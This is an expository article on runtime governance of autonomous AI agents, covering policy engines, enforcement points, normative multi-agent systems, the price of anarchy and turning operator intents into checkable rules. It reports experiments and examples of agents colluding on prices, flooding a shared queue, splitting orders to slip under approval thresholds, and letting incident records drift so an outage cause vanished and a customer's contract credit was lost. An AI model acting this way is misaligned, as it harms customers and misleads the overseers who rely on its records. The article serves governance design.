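# Runtime governance of autonomous agents: keeping local decisions in line with system-wide goals

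## What is runtime governance of autonomous agents?

Runtime governance of autonomous agents is the practice of checking, coordinating, correcting and sometimes stopping software agents while they work, so that their separate decisions together serve their operator's overall goals. Much of its theory comes from older work on self-managing computer systems and groups of robots. It has become more important in practice now that companies let language models place orders, move money and change settings.

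Suppose three departments in a company each use a purchasing program, one to order spare parts for maintenance, one to order chemicals for the laboratory, and one to order computer hardware. The programs share a quarterly budget of €100,000, and each department judges its program only by how many of the department's own requests it fills. By the tenth week, €90,000 has been spent, and one morning each program finds a sensible order for €6,000. The remaining €10,000 would cover any one of these orders, but all three together would exceed the budget by €8,000, even though no program has made a mistake by its department's standard.

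Each of these programs is an agent, meaning software that chooses and carries out actions by itself to pursue an objective someone gave it. Recent writing on governance mostly uses the term for a narrower class. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and uses a language model to determine at runtime which actions to take, in what order and how many. The broader sense also includes pricing bots, network controllers and mobile robots. The local objective is what a single agent has to achieve, here filling its department's orders. The system-wide goal is what the operator wants from all agents together, here ending the quarter within budget with the urgent orders filled.

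A goal like this doesn't restrain agents until someone turns it into a policy, a rule that software can evaluate about what agents may, must or must not do. An example is "Total orders this quarter may not exceed €100,000." Kaptein and colleagues let a policy depend on which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next, and a record of facts shared across all agents. The budget rule needs the shared record because the maintenance agent's own history contains nothing about chemicals. The changing facts a policy depends on, such as the money already spent, are called its policy state. Kaptein and colleagues also require a policy to always give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision later.

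The governor is the component outside the agents that checks, coordinates or stops them at runtime. Its policy engine evaluates a proposed action against the policies and returns a verdict. The verdict takes effect at the enforcement point, which sits in the action's path, for example a gateway that every order must pass through to reach a supplier. The governor's position outside the agents matters because, as Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) observe in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, a check inside the agent's own process can fail together with the agent, and the same team maintains both under the same pressure. An agent that can write and run code might even bypass such a check.

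### Training, testing and audit

Training is the earliest stage at which developers can shape an agent's behaviour. In the widely known Constitutional AI method, a language model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and is then trained on the results. *Think Before You Act*, a 2026 proposal for agents to check rules themselves, describes the outcome as probabilistic compliance, meaning that the model usually follows the principles but is not guaranteed to in any given case. It also notes that runtime rules are explicit and that an operator can change them without retraining. Training can make the purchasing agents thrifty and honest about prices, and it probably helps in situations that no rule covers, but they cannot learn from it that €10,000 is left this morning. Oswal and Cadeddu argue more generally that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its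 authority, because alignment is a property of the model, while authority depends on how the model is deployed.

An operator can rewrite the instructions in a prompt at any moment, as with runtime rules, but these instructions only influence what the agent tends to do, much as training does. They don't block an action the agent proposes anyway. In a simulated market studied in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a prohibition in the prompt gave no reliable improvement. Ordinary access permissions do block actions, but usually without regard to circumstances. A purchasing agent with permission to order can do so regardless of what the other two did five minutes earlier.

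Tests before release catch faults that recur, such as an agent confusing net and gross prices or ordering from a blocked supplier. They are weaker when behaviour varies from run to run. Kaptein and colleagues note that the same agent may take different steps on the same task, so there is no single behaviour to verify in advance. Joint behaviour is even harder to test because it depends on which other agents are running and what they are doing. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes how financial institutions commonly specify, test, authorise and monitor each component separately, and argues that such checks cannot establish what a population of interacting agents will do. Our three purchasing agents could pass every individual test and still overspend together. Testing all three together would help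 if the test conditions resembled those of the quarter in which they later worked.

Audit reviews an agent's actions after they happen. It can find patterns that nobody thought to look for, and it is the only option when a company rents an outside agent whose provider supplies logs but no way to intercept actions. However, it cannot prevent an action. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that an authorisation decision that does not precede the effect is a report rather than a control. This limitation matters most when an action is hard to reverse. A company can return surplus laptops, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudulent supplier.

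Runtime governance covers the period between testing and audit, but it applies only to actions that pass through an enforcement point and to goals that someone has expressed as rules or measurements. In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe, every request also waits for the governor's decision, and if the governor fails, the agents can do nothing until it recovers. These arguments come from design experience and reasoning. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, Oswal and Cadeddu state that their paper is not an evaluation, and both papers have authors who work for companies that build such systems. The case for acting before an effect occurs seems sound on logic alone, but how well governors do this has to be tested empirically.

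### Two older traditions

The first tradition began as an answer to the difficulty of running large computer systems. In 2001 IBM warned that software was becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair by hand. Two of its researchers set out a response, autonomic computing, in which systems manage themselves according to objectives that administrators set. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, pair each managed element, which might be a printer, a database or a whole business, with an autonomic manager. The manager runs a loop of four steps around a shared store of knowledge:

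1. It monitors the managed element and its surroundings.
2. It analyses the measurements.
3. It plans a change.
4. It executes the plan, after which monitoring picks up the consequences.

Engineers abbreviate this as MAPE-K, where K stands for knowledge. For the purchasing agents, the loop might measure spending each day, predict that the money will run out in week eleven, choose a lower limit for single orders, and enforce it.

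Kephart and Chess acknowledged that, even with the loop, people still have to supply the policies, and that a self-managing system greatly magnifies the consequences of any error in them. They thought it virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones. Even if every element has a good loop, the system as a whole may not behave well. They called it highly nontrivial to find rules for individual elements that produce a desired global behaviour. They also warned that when many elements adapt to one another at once, the adjustments are not guaranteed to settle.

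Research on normative multi-agent systems, the other tradition, starts from the collective. A norm is an explicit rule about how the members of a system should behave. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. They proposed a social law that the designers fix in advance, such as "keep to the right of the path". If every robot obeys, the robots avoid head-on collisions without negotiation or a central arbiter. Putting a single programmer in charge of every possible encounter would be difficult because no individual will control all the robots and the set of robots keeps changing. Letting the robots negotiate whenever two of them are about to collide may mean negotiating at every step.

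Choosing how strict the law should be is hard, because restricting every agent makes the others more predictable but also removes options from each agent's own plans. One of Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws sends every robot along the same snake-like tour of a square grid. No robots collide and each one reaches its destination, but on a grid with n rows and n columns, even a trip to a nearby square can take on the order of n² steps. A more flexible law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid and allows much shorter routes. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if, for every pair of states between which an agent may need to move, the agent has a legal plan that is sure to get it from one to the other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, meaning that no known method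 solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. They found this less worrying because designers need to solve the problem only once, before the system runs, and they identified more structured systems for which it becomes tractable.

A useful law in this sense protects each agent's ability to reach its own goals. Managing a shared budget requires more than that, and later researchers generalised the idea so that designers could state an objective for the whole system. The theory also assumes that agents will obey the laws, which is more awkward because, as Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out, agents from different designers may find some laws irrational to follow.

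Electronic institutions address that difficulty. They are software environments that impose norms on agents whose inner workings the institution can neither inspect nor change. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, a 2007 chapter by Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, distinguishes two ways of giving a norm effect. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as a chess program does when it offers no way to move a rook diagonally. Enforcement leaves violations possible, checks for them and reacts, as a referee does at a live match. Enforcement therefore needs further norms that specify who checks and what happens after a violation. In the chapter's example, from organ allocation, one norm bans the use of racial data, and others require an inspection every two months and a fine for a hospital that breaks the ban. AMELI, an early software framework for electronic institutions, relied on regimentation. It attached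 to each agent a filter that let only permitted actions through. These filters were called "governors", a narrower use of the word than the one above, since each served a single agent.

Grossi and colleagues argue that full regimentation, which makes every violation impossible, can slow everyone down. For example, a postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by having the courier wait while each recipient opens the parcel, but few people would want that service. They also hold that violations can sometimes benefit the system. Enforcement, however, raises the question of who checks the enforcing agents, and who checks those checkers in turn. Grossi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that designers program the enforcing agents to obey, though they admitted that this assumption might become obsolete. It looks weaker today because, as Kaptein and colleagues note, it is now fashionable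 to use one agent to judge another, and such a judge may itself err or vary.

The normative tradition adds the revision of rules, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call meta-governance, to regimentation and enforcement. In the purchasing case, the company regiments the budget rule if its gateway rejects any order that exceeds the remaining budget. It enforces the rule if it lets the order through and then cuts the agent's spending limit. If the gateway blocks an order for a replacement pump while a cellar is flooding, the company should probably revise the rule to add an exception for emergencies.

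Some recent designs explicitly join the two traditions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), for example, places a governance layer between a robot's planning software and its movements. The layer is organised as a MAPE-K loop and combines regimentation before an action with recovery after something has gone wrong. Across 1,000 randomised simulated trials, it intercepted about 96% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during execution, it cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to about 22%.

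### The tasks of a governor

For the purchasing agents, the work of governing comes down to eight tasks:

- Translate goals: turn "stay within budget without starving urgent work" into policies that software can evaluate.
- Validate actions: check each order before it reaches a supplier.
- Keep agents in step: make sure that two agents do not act on different ideas of how much money is left.
- Settle conflicts: decide what happens when the laboratory and the IT department both need the last €6,000.
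- Secure convergence: see to it that agents which keep adjusting to one another, for instance by ordering ever earlier, reach a stable state.
- Set incentives: arrange rewards and penalties so that an agent does better by its own measure when it respects the shared budget.
- Watch the whole: measure patterns that no single order reveals, such as one supplier winning nearly all the business.
- Intervene: reduce what agents may do, from closer supervision to a full stop, when those measurements signal trouble.

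## Why can agents that each do their job well harm the whole?

The three purchasing agents overspent because each order used money that the other two were relying on, and no agent's objective included that loss. Much the same can happen with computing time, where the loss to the whole system is easier to calculate.

### Four agents and a shared server

Suppose four agents each have one job to run. Each can send it to a shared server, which takes n minutes per job when n agents use it, or to a private server of its own, which always takes 4.5 minutes. An agent whose objective is to finish quickly will choose the shared server whatever the others do. Even if the other three are already there, its job takes 4 minutes instead of 4.5. So all four use the shared server, each waits 4 minutes, and the total is 16 minutes. Other arrangements would give these totals:

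| Agents on the shared server | Minutes on the shared server | Minutes on private servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The total is lowest, at 13 minutes, when two agents share and two use their own servers. The fourth agent to join the shared server saves itself half a minute, which is all its objective measures, but it slows each of the other three by a full minute, so the total rises by 2.5 minutes.

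The better arrangement wouldn't last if the agents were free to choose, because an agent on a private server could switch and cut its waiting time from 4.5 minutes to 3. When all four share, nobody gains by leaving. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, which means no agent can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The price of anarchy is the total cost (here, waiting time) in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost any arrangement could achieve. Our example has only one equilibrium, so its price of anarchy is 16/13, or about 1.23. The agents therefore spend about 23% more time waiting than they would in the best arrangement.

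The maximum value of this ratio depends on how delay grows with load. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) studied networks whose users choose their own routes. They proved that if the delay on each link is a linear function of its traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, whatever the shape of the network. The server example reaches this limit if the private servers take 4 minutes instead of 4.5. All four agents using the shared server is still an equilibrium, since none gains by leaving, and their delays total 16 minutes, compared with a best possible total of 12.

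However, the proof assumes that each agent accounts for a negligible part of the traffic, like one car on a motorway. Our four agents each make up a quarter of it. *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, 2005) shows that when agents cannot split their jobs, the limit rises to 2.5 for jobs of equal size and about 2.618 for jobs of unequal size. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) describes a later argument that the limit returns to 4/3 when there are very many such jobs, because they then behave approximately like negligible ones. A company with a few large agents therefore has a weaker guarantee than one with thousands of small ones.

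Neither guarantee holds if delay rises more steeply, as it often does when a server is close to capacity. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that the ratio has no upper limit if there is no restriction on how steeply delay rises. However, they also proved that when each agent is negligible, selfish routing never causes more total delay than an ideal planner would incur with twice as much traffic. Awerbuch and colleagues point out that no such guarantee exists for whole jobs, even if the planner's traffic is multiplied by a larger fixed number.

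Adding capacity can make the problem worse. Roughgarden and Tardos illustrate this with Braess's paradox. Two routes lead from start to finish. One has a narrow stretch followed by a wide one, and the other has the reverse. The delay on a narrow stretch equals the fraction of all traffic that uses it, while the delay on a wide stretch is always 1. Traffic splits evenly, so every trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. Now someone builds a shortcut with no delay from the end of one narrow stretch to the start of the other. A narrow stretch never takes longer than a wide one, so all the traffic goes through both narrow stretches, and every trip takes 1 + 1 = 2. Similarly, a new tool or a faster connection could slow down every agent in a company even though each uses it sensibly.

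### Four causes

A system can fail to meet its overall specification even when every agent meets its own. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger et al., 2024) explains that a designer has to split the specification for the whole system into one for each agent, and part of it can get lost. In one of the paper's simulations, two agents start in different rooms, and each has to reach a target in the other's room. Both take the shortest path, arrive at the only door at the same moment, and block each other until the simulation ends.

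The remedy depends on what went wrong. The shared server is overused because each agent gains by using it, while much of the harm falls on the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a more extreme case from a set of laboratory experiments in which all the agents were Claude models, Anthropic's own language models. Researchers asked a group of agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

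An agent benefits from sending more requests as long as the others send few. When they all send more, none has an advantage and the system has to handle the extra load. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted from a well-coordinated group, so the price of anarchy for this run cannot be calculated. A commentary on the experiments, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), recommends that the system itself cap requests and impose waiting times between them, since agents cannot be relied on to restrain themselves.

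A cap is less useful when agents have incompatible instructions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Gradient Institute, gives the invented example of a retailer with two agents. One has to keep products available, and the other has to minimise the money tied up in unsold stock. When a product occasionally sells out, the first agent orders three months' supply, and the second delays the orders to save cash. The first then marks every order as critical. The second starts requiring the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and surpluses. More warehouse space or cash would not solve this, because the two targets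 conflict. Anthropic set up a starker version by ordering three agents to migrate the same program, each to a different programming language.

Agents can also get in each other's way when they make the same choice without any reason to prefer it. In an early version of an experiment in which 30 agents were to build a computer game together, all of them started at the same time, and 18 gave their branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop without a set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to create something impressive, more than half the agents built either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other throughout, those with similar projects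 ran into similar failures.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, surrounding software and context. If these are alike, the agents will tend to act alike, even with a huge range of options. This is harmless for story titles but undermines the usual reasons for having several agents check something. Suppose a company has three agents inspect every invoice, and each misses 10% of forgeries. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one forgery in 1,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three could miss as many as one in ten, and their agreement would make the forged invoices look more trustworthy.

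The last cause, collusion, differs from the others because all the agents benefit and the harm falls on someone else. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each agent had the same wholesale cost of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, sellers keep undercutting each other until the price falls to cost. When the agents had a private channel, one warned the others in the first round that a price war would cut everyone's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

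Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents, but they still matched each other's prices to the penny by using the public board where they listed their offers. This may be tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices up without making an agreement. Tacit collusion is harder to establish than open collusion because competing sellers with equal costs may also end up at the same price. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices stayed above 10, which would help distinguish the two explanations. If they stayed far above it, a rule against private messages would have done little to help customers.

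These experiments show that such failures can occur, but not how common they are. They were laboratory tests of one developer's models, and the queue figure comes from a single run. According to the commentary, Anthropic released no formal paper, appendix or code with them. Anthropic expects more variety in practice, since agents will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claudes. Variety should help most against identical choices. I expect it to help less against overuse, because the four agents in the server example would still crowd onto the shared machine if they came from different developers but each tried to finish quickly.

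### What gets lost between agents

Reid and colleagues look at companies that control all their agents themselves. They identify six failure modes, each with an invented example:

- Cascading reliability failures: one agent's mistake spreads to others that rely on it. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and the agents for procurement, production and logistics all prepare for the larger number.
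- Communication failures: a message loses or changes its meaning. An agent that manages a power grid reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and another agent tells the public that power is back.
- Monoculture collapse: agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same input. Five fraud detectors derived from one model all miss a new scheme.
- Conformity bias: agents reinforce an early error instead of checking it. A panel of strategy agents falls in line with one that favours social media campaigns and overlooks better ways to reach customers.
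- Deficient theory of mind: agents misjudge what others know or will do. One agent stocks up on games consoles for an expected surge in demand, while another raises the price by 250% and kills the demand.
- Mixed motive dynamics: agents pursue their separate targets at the organisation's expense, as the retailer's two agents did.

More reliable agents would make cascades rarer, because a cascade can start when one agent does its job badly, for example by misreading a chart. Conformity is harder to fix this way, because the group may go wrong even when each agent reasons acceptably from what it has heard.

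Anthropic tested something close to this with a task from social psychology. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held further facts that should have led the group to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of most models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, reached about 85%. Better models evidently narrow the gap, but even Mythos 5 did worse in a group than one agent with all the facts.

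Teams may have advantages that make up for this, at least by some measures. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, set in a consultancy and a software team. The teams were better at achieving business goals but less aligned, meaning broadly that their conduct was further from what people would want. A summary by the same researchers has "Can Be" instead of "Are" in its title, which seems wiser for a finding from two kinds of workplace.

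*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an April 2026 essay by Rohit Krishnan on his blog Strange Loop Canon, traces step by step how a team can go wrong. Krishnan built a simulated service company with email, chat, work orders and billing records. Five agents ran it, one each for operations, finance, customer relations, engineering, and risk and compliance. They had to deal with an outage at an important customer, a medical company, while evidence about the cause came in gradually. In round five, all of them received the decisive evidence.

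By then the account of the outage had already begun to drift from the facts. The finance agent wrote a line about "release timing" that left out a decision to hold back an approval. The engineering agent based its note on that line and dropped the decision altogether. The operations agent read the engineering note and moved the work order to "monitoring". By round six, the company's records left out the cause of the outage. The agents had also stopped the clock that measured the outage against the service contract, even though it had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit and a review. Despite the decisive evidence, they wrote five more reports in line with the earlier account. Pressure from the simulated leadership made no apparent difference.

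When Krishnan ran a single agent through the same scenario with the same random seeds, it did not drift. He concludes that the agents were individually aligned and that the fault arose from their interaction. The comparison is suggestive, but it may not isolate the number of agents as the cause, because each of the five agents could see and change only part of the company's systems, while a single agent doing all the work would presumably have seen more. The essay doesn't give the number of runs or name the models, so we can't infer from it how often a team would drift.

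Krishnan reports that he had to search for a long time to find a setting that produced the effect. In the failed attempts, the agents stayed cautious when the scenario looked like a test of whether they would lie about a cause, and they kept an incident's high severity rating when the evidence clearly showed it was serious. They handled the contract clock properly in an early scenario where the correct use of the official controls was obvious. In other versions, he accidentally coached them towards the truth by prompting them to read carefully and revise outdated explanations, or by showing them the raw evidence too early.

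Shared documents also prevented the drift. Krishnan writes that once every role could see the same lasting memo, the company behaved like a group editing a single note. This spoiled the experiment for him, but it may be the essay's most useful result for a company that runs such agents. He suggests having one agent keep the record and direct the others' work, though he did not test whether that would be enough.

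## How does a system-wide goal become a rule that software can check?

Suppose the operator of a mobile network gives its management software this instruction: "Keep delay in this district under 20 milliseconds at the lowest energy use." Network engineers call such an instruction an intent. It specifies an outcome and lets the agents choose how to achieve it, for example by tilting antennas, shifting traffic between masts or putting some transmitters to sleep. A colleague would understand it well enough, but software can't check it yet because it doesn't specify whose delay counts, over what period, or whether one slow data packet breaks the limit.

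*Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks* (Demirel, Wang and Soldati of Ericsson, 2026) distinguishes service intents, which describe the connection customers should get, from operational intents, which concern how the operator runs the network. According to the paper, an operational intent must not compromise a service intent, because a mobile network exists to provide connections. In the district's instruction, the delay limit is a service intent and the energy saving is an operational intent, so the agents may save only as much energy as the delay limit allows.

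### From a sentence to a calculation

*From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026), a longer preprint by the same team, sets out a template for such requirements. Each requirement needs a quantity, a unit, a comparison, a threshold, a scope and a way of combining many measurements into one number. The sample template includes a delay limit of 20 milliseconds, applied to each user separately at the 95th percentile over ten-second windows. This means at least 95% of a user's measurements in each window must be 20 milliseconds or less.

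Whether the network passes can depend on how the measurements are combined. If 94 packets take 10 milliseconds and six take 100, the average is 15.4 milliseconds, which is within the 20-millisecond limit, but the 95th percentile is 100 milliseconds, five times the limit.

With the template filled in, the intent becomes a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise f(ω) subject to gᵢ(ω) ≤ bᵢ for every limit i

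Here ω stands for the settings the software can adjust, f(ω) is the energy the network uses with those settings, g₁(ω) is the resulting delay, and b₁ is 20 milliseconds. Further limits, such as a cap on failed transmissions, would be g₂, g₃ and so on. Suppose the district has only three possible settings:

| Setting | Delay (95th percentile) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 25 ms | 60 kW |
| Balanced | 18 ms | 70 kW |
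| Fast | 12 ms | 90 kW |

The solution is the balanced setting, because it uses less power than the other setting that respects the limit. In a real network nobody has a formula for f or g, so Demirel and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation. The software tries a setting, measures the result, and updates a statistical model that it uses to choose the next setting. It favours settings that will probably respect the limits, but it can still break a limit while learning.

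In this formulation the delay limit is a hard constraint, so no energy saving can justify exceeding it. The operator could instead trade delay off against power by minimising power plus w times delay, where w is the extra power, in kilowatts, that the operator would accept to cut delay by one millisecond. The economy setting is best with w = 1, the balanced setting with w = 2, and the fast setting with w = 4. Someone has to choose w, because it can't be inferred from the original sentence. A hard constraint avoids that choice, but it treats a delay of 20.1 milliseconds as failure and 19.9 as complete success.

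An obligation with a deadline differs from both. Suppose the operator must notify a hospital within an hour whenever delay stays above the limit for ten minutes. This duty doesn't rule out any of the three settings, and the operator breaks it only if the hour passes without a notification. To check it, software has to store the duty and track the time.

### Splitting the goal among agents

A district has many agents, and each needs a part of the goal that it can act on. *AgentRAN* (Elkael, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy of language-model agents that pass intents down in ordinary language. In its worked example, a manager agent has to keep the round trip for critical traffic within 20 milliseconds. It first asks the agents below it for reports. The agent for the uplink, from devices to the mast, reports congestion and several devices with poor connections. The agent for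 the downlink is using only 43% of its capacity. The manager gives the downlink a limit of 4 milliseconds and the uplink 16, and tells a third agent to raise the transmission power of the poorly connected devices.

Since 4 + 16 = 20, any round trip that meets both limits also meets the overall limit. Percentiles don't add this way. If each direction meets its limit 95% of the time, a different 5% of round trips could fail in each, so only 90% are guaranteed to meet both. To guarantee 95% overall, the manager could require 97.5% in each direction. Energy goals are also hard to split. An agent told only to save power would have refused the increase that helped the uplink meet its limit.

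The 20-millisecond split is an illustration. Elkael and colleagues tested the method on data rates and power. They ran a live 5G network in an indoor laboratory with three devices, which stood in for home broadband connections and battery-powered cameras. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, without special training. After five minutes, the operator announced an emergency in which the cameras needed at least 30 megabits per second. The agents throttled the broadband connections, and the cameras' rate rose from about 20 megabits per second to between 30 and 40. When the operator later asked the agents to save the cameras' batteries, power fell by about 200 milliwatts from its level during the emergency.

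Across ten runs, every sub-intent contained the information its agent needed. But the 30-megabit minimum did not work as a hard constraint. About 50 seconds into the emergency, the scheduling agent gave some capacity back to the broadband users, and the cameras briefly fell below their minimum until the agent detected the shortfall and reversed the change. The test also covered only ten runs with three devices, whereas a district would have many more agents sharing one limit.

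### When a limit cannot be met

Sometimes an agent lower down finds that it can't meet its share, perhaps because a user is in a basement with hardly any signal. Elkael and colleagues have such limits travel back up the hierarchy so that higher agents can revise the intent. Demirel and colleagues work out a procedure for this:

1. A monitor calculates how often recent measurements broke a limit, and raises an alert when the share gets too high. The alert ends only at a clearly lower share, so that it doesn't flicker on and off.
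2. A language model reads the figures and recommends raising the limit, lowering it or leaving it alone, with a reason.
3. A fixed formula determines the size of the change, subject to a maximum step, a lower and an upper bound, and a waiting period between changes.
4. The software records the old and new limits, and the optimiser continues with the new one.

In their example, streaming users should get at least 7 megabits per second "whenever possible". When 60% of the measurements fell short, the procedure lowered the minimum to 6.92 megabits per second. In a simulation in the later article, Demirel and colleagues let the minimum fall to 4.25 megabits per second, and the total throughput of the cell, the area one transmitter serves, rose by 7.0%. Keeping the original minimum had used up capacity on users with poor reception when other users could have made better use of it.

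Whether this counts as success depends on what the operator meant. The words "whenever possible" suggest some flexibility, but a contract with a hospital might not. Demirel and colleagues propose that the template specify which requirements a lower agent may relax, under what conditions and how far. Without such bounds, software that can rewrite its own limits can always meet them. If it raised the district's limit from 20 to 25 milliseconds, the economy setting would become the best choice and every report would show compliance. Reports should therefore also use the record of changes to compare performance with the original limit.

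### Permissions and duties

Other goals concern who may do what, and what they must do afterwards. Deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty, has terms for these. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses it, called AgenticRei, which builds on a policy language from 2003. A policy can contain permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. A dispensation releases an agent from an obligation.

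One of their examples governs a payments agent. In plain words, the agent must not make a high-value payment on its own. It may do so with the treasury's approval, but it must then report the payment within 15 days to FinCEN, the US authority for financial crime. If the other party belongs to an exempt class, the agent need not report. The published policy uses a formal language for web data, and in shortened form it looks like this:

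```
Prohibition   A: payments agent, execute payment, if high value
Permission    B: payments agent, execute payment, if treasury approval
                 provision: C
Obligation    C: payments agent, file report, to FinCEN   # 15 days
Dispensation  D: payments agent, file report, if exempt party
Priority         B over A
Priority         D over C
Default          forbid whatever no rule permits
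```

When the engine permits the payment, the "provision" in rule B creates the duty in rule C. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a vendor's proposal, similarly has every evaluation return a decision and a set of obligations. The next section explains how an engine evaluates such rules at runtime.

Even this short policy doesn't quite match its description. Joshi and colleagues write that the duty to report applies above a regulatory threshold, but rule B applies it to every approved payment. The 15 days appear only in a comment for human readers. Taken alone, the policy would also block routine small payments, because the only permission requires the treasury's approval. The example is an illustration, and a company would presumably have other policies for routine payments. Still, experts in the language wrote it, and most companies would have less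 expertise.

AgenticRei can reliably record an obligation, but it can't make the agent fulfil it. It tracks the deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. A company that needs certainty could make the duty a condition of the action, for example by withholding a payment until the required report exists. This only works for duties that can be fulfilled before the action.

### When policies contradict each other

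Rules A and B contradict each other whenever the treasury has approved a high-value payment, since A forbids it and B permits it. AgenticRei resolves this by giving B priority over A, and that priority is itself a rule that an auditor can inspect. Cedar, a widely used policy language, always lets a prohibition override a permission. Joshi and colleagues argue that such engines cannot express this kind of policy. Their claim seems too strong if only the verdict matters, because a policy author can write the exception into the prohibition: "no high-value payments unless the treasury has approved." Named priorities make it easier to see who may override whom, but somebody has to notice each contradiction first. AgenticRei doesn't yet have a tool that finds contradictions in advance, so a policy author who overlooks one may discover it only when an action triggers both rules.

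Giving the prohibition precedence is a cautious default, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between a prohibition and a duty. Suppose one policy requires the district's agents to switch off any transmitter that has been nearly idle for an hour, and another forbids them to switch off transmitters that cover a hospital. If the prohibition takes precedence when a hospital transmitter is nearly idle, patients keep their connection, but the agent still has a duty to switch it off and may keep trying. A dispensation that waives this duty for hospital transmitters would resolve the conflict.

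When numerical limits contradict each other, no setting can satisfy them all. If the operator capped power at 65 kilowatts, the economy setting would be too slow and the other two would use too much power. The software would then have to relax one limit or report that the intent is impossible. The conflict is harder to resolve when the contradictory intents belong to different agents and neither can see the other's, a case covered in a later section.

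### Goals that resist translation

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers criteria for deciding which goals should become runtime rules. A good candidate depends on something software can observe before the agent acts, requires little judgement, and prevents harm that would be hard to undo. For a purchasing agent, "order only from approved suppliers" and "get human approval above €5,000" are good candidates. "Rank suppliers in a way that is fair, explainable and contestable" is a poor one, and Koch would leave it to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review. The criteria are sensible, but this is a position paper and doesn't test them.

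Turning a goal like fairness into a rule that software can check is risky because the rule may not match what is fair. For example, a company might decide that no supplier may win more than 40% of its orders. Software can check that easily, but the rule could pass a ranking that ignores every new supplier and fail one that rightly favours the only reliable supplier.

Even when a goal is clear, its measurement can also fail to capture it fully. A limit on the 95th percentile doesn't cover the slowest 5% of packets, and a video call may freeze if those packets arrive together. If the software counts only the network's own energy use, it can save power by switching off a nearby transmitter, while customers' phones use more battery power to reach a more distant one. Agents that optimise a measurement are likely to find such gaps, a problem often called Goodhart's law. The retailer's agent exploited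 such a gap when it split its orders into purchases of $9,999, and an agent could get around a €5,000 approval threshold the same way unless the rule also added up related orders.

Whether a network meets a reliability guarantee can depend on the period over which reliability is measured. Demirel and colleagues simulated an intent that guaranteed 99.99% reliability for critical traffic, and the network exceeded that level during 94% of the run. It lost only a few packets. But if reliability is measured every second, as in their later article, a service that sends fewer than 10,000 packets per second misses 99.99% as soon as it loses one. Over the whole run, the same losses might have been acceptable. The operator's wording didn't specify a period, so the choice of one partly determined whether the network met the guarantee.

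### What a language model can get wrong

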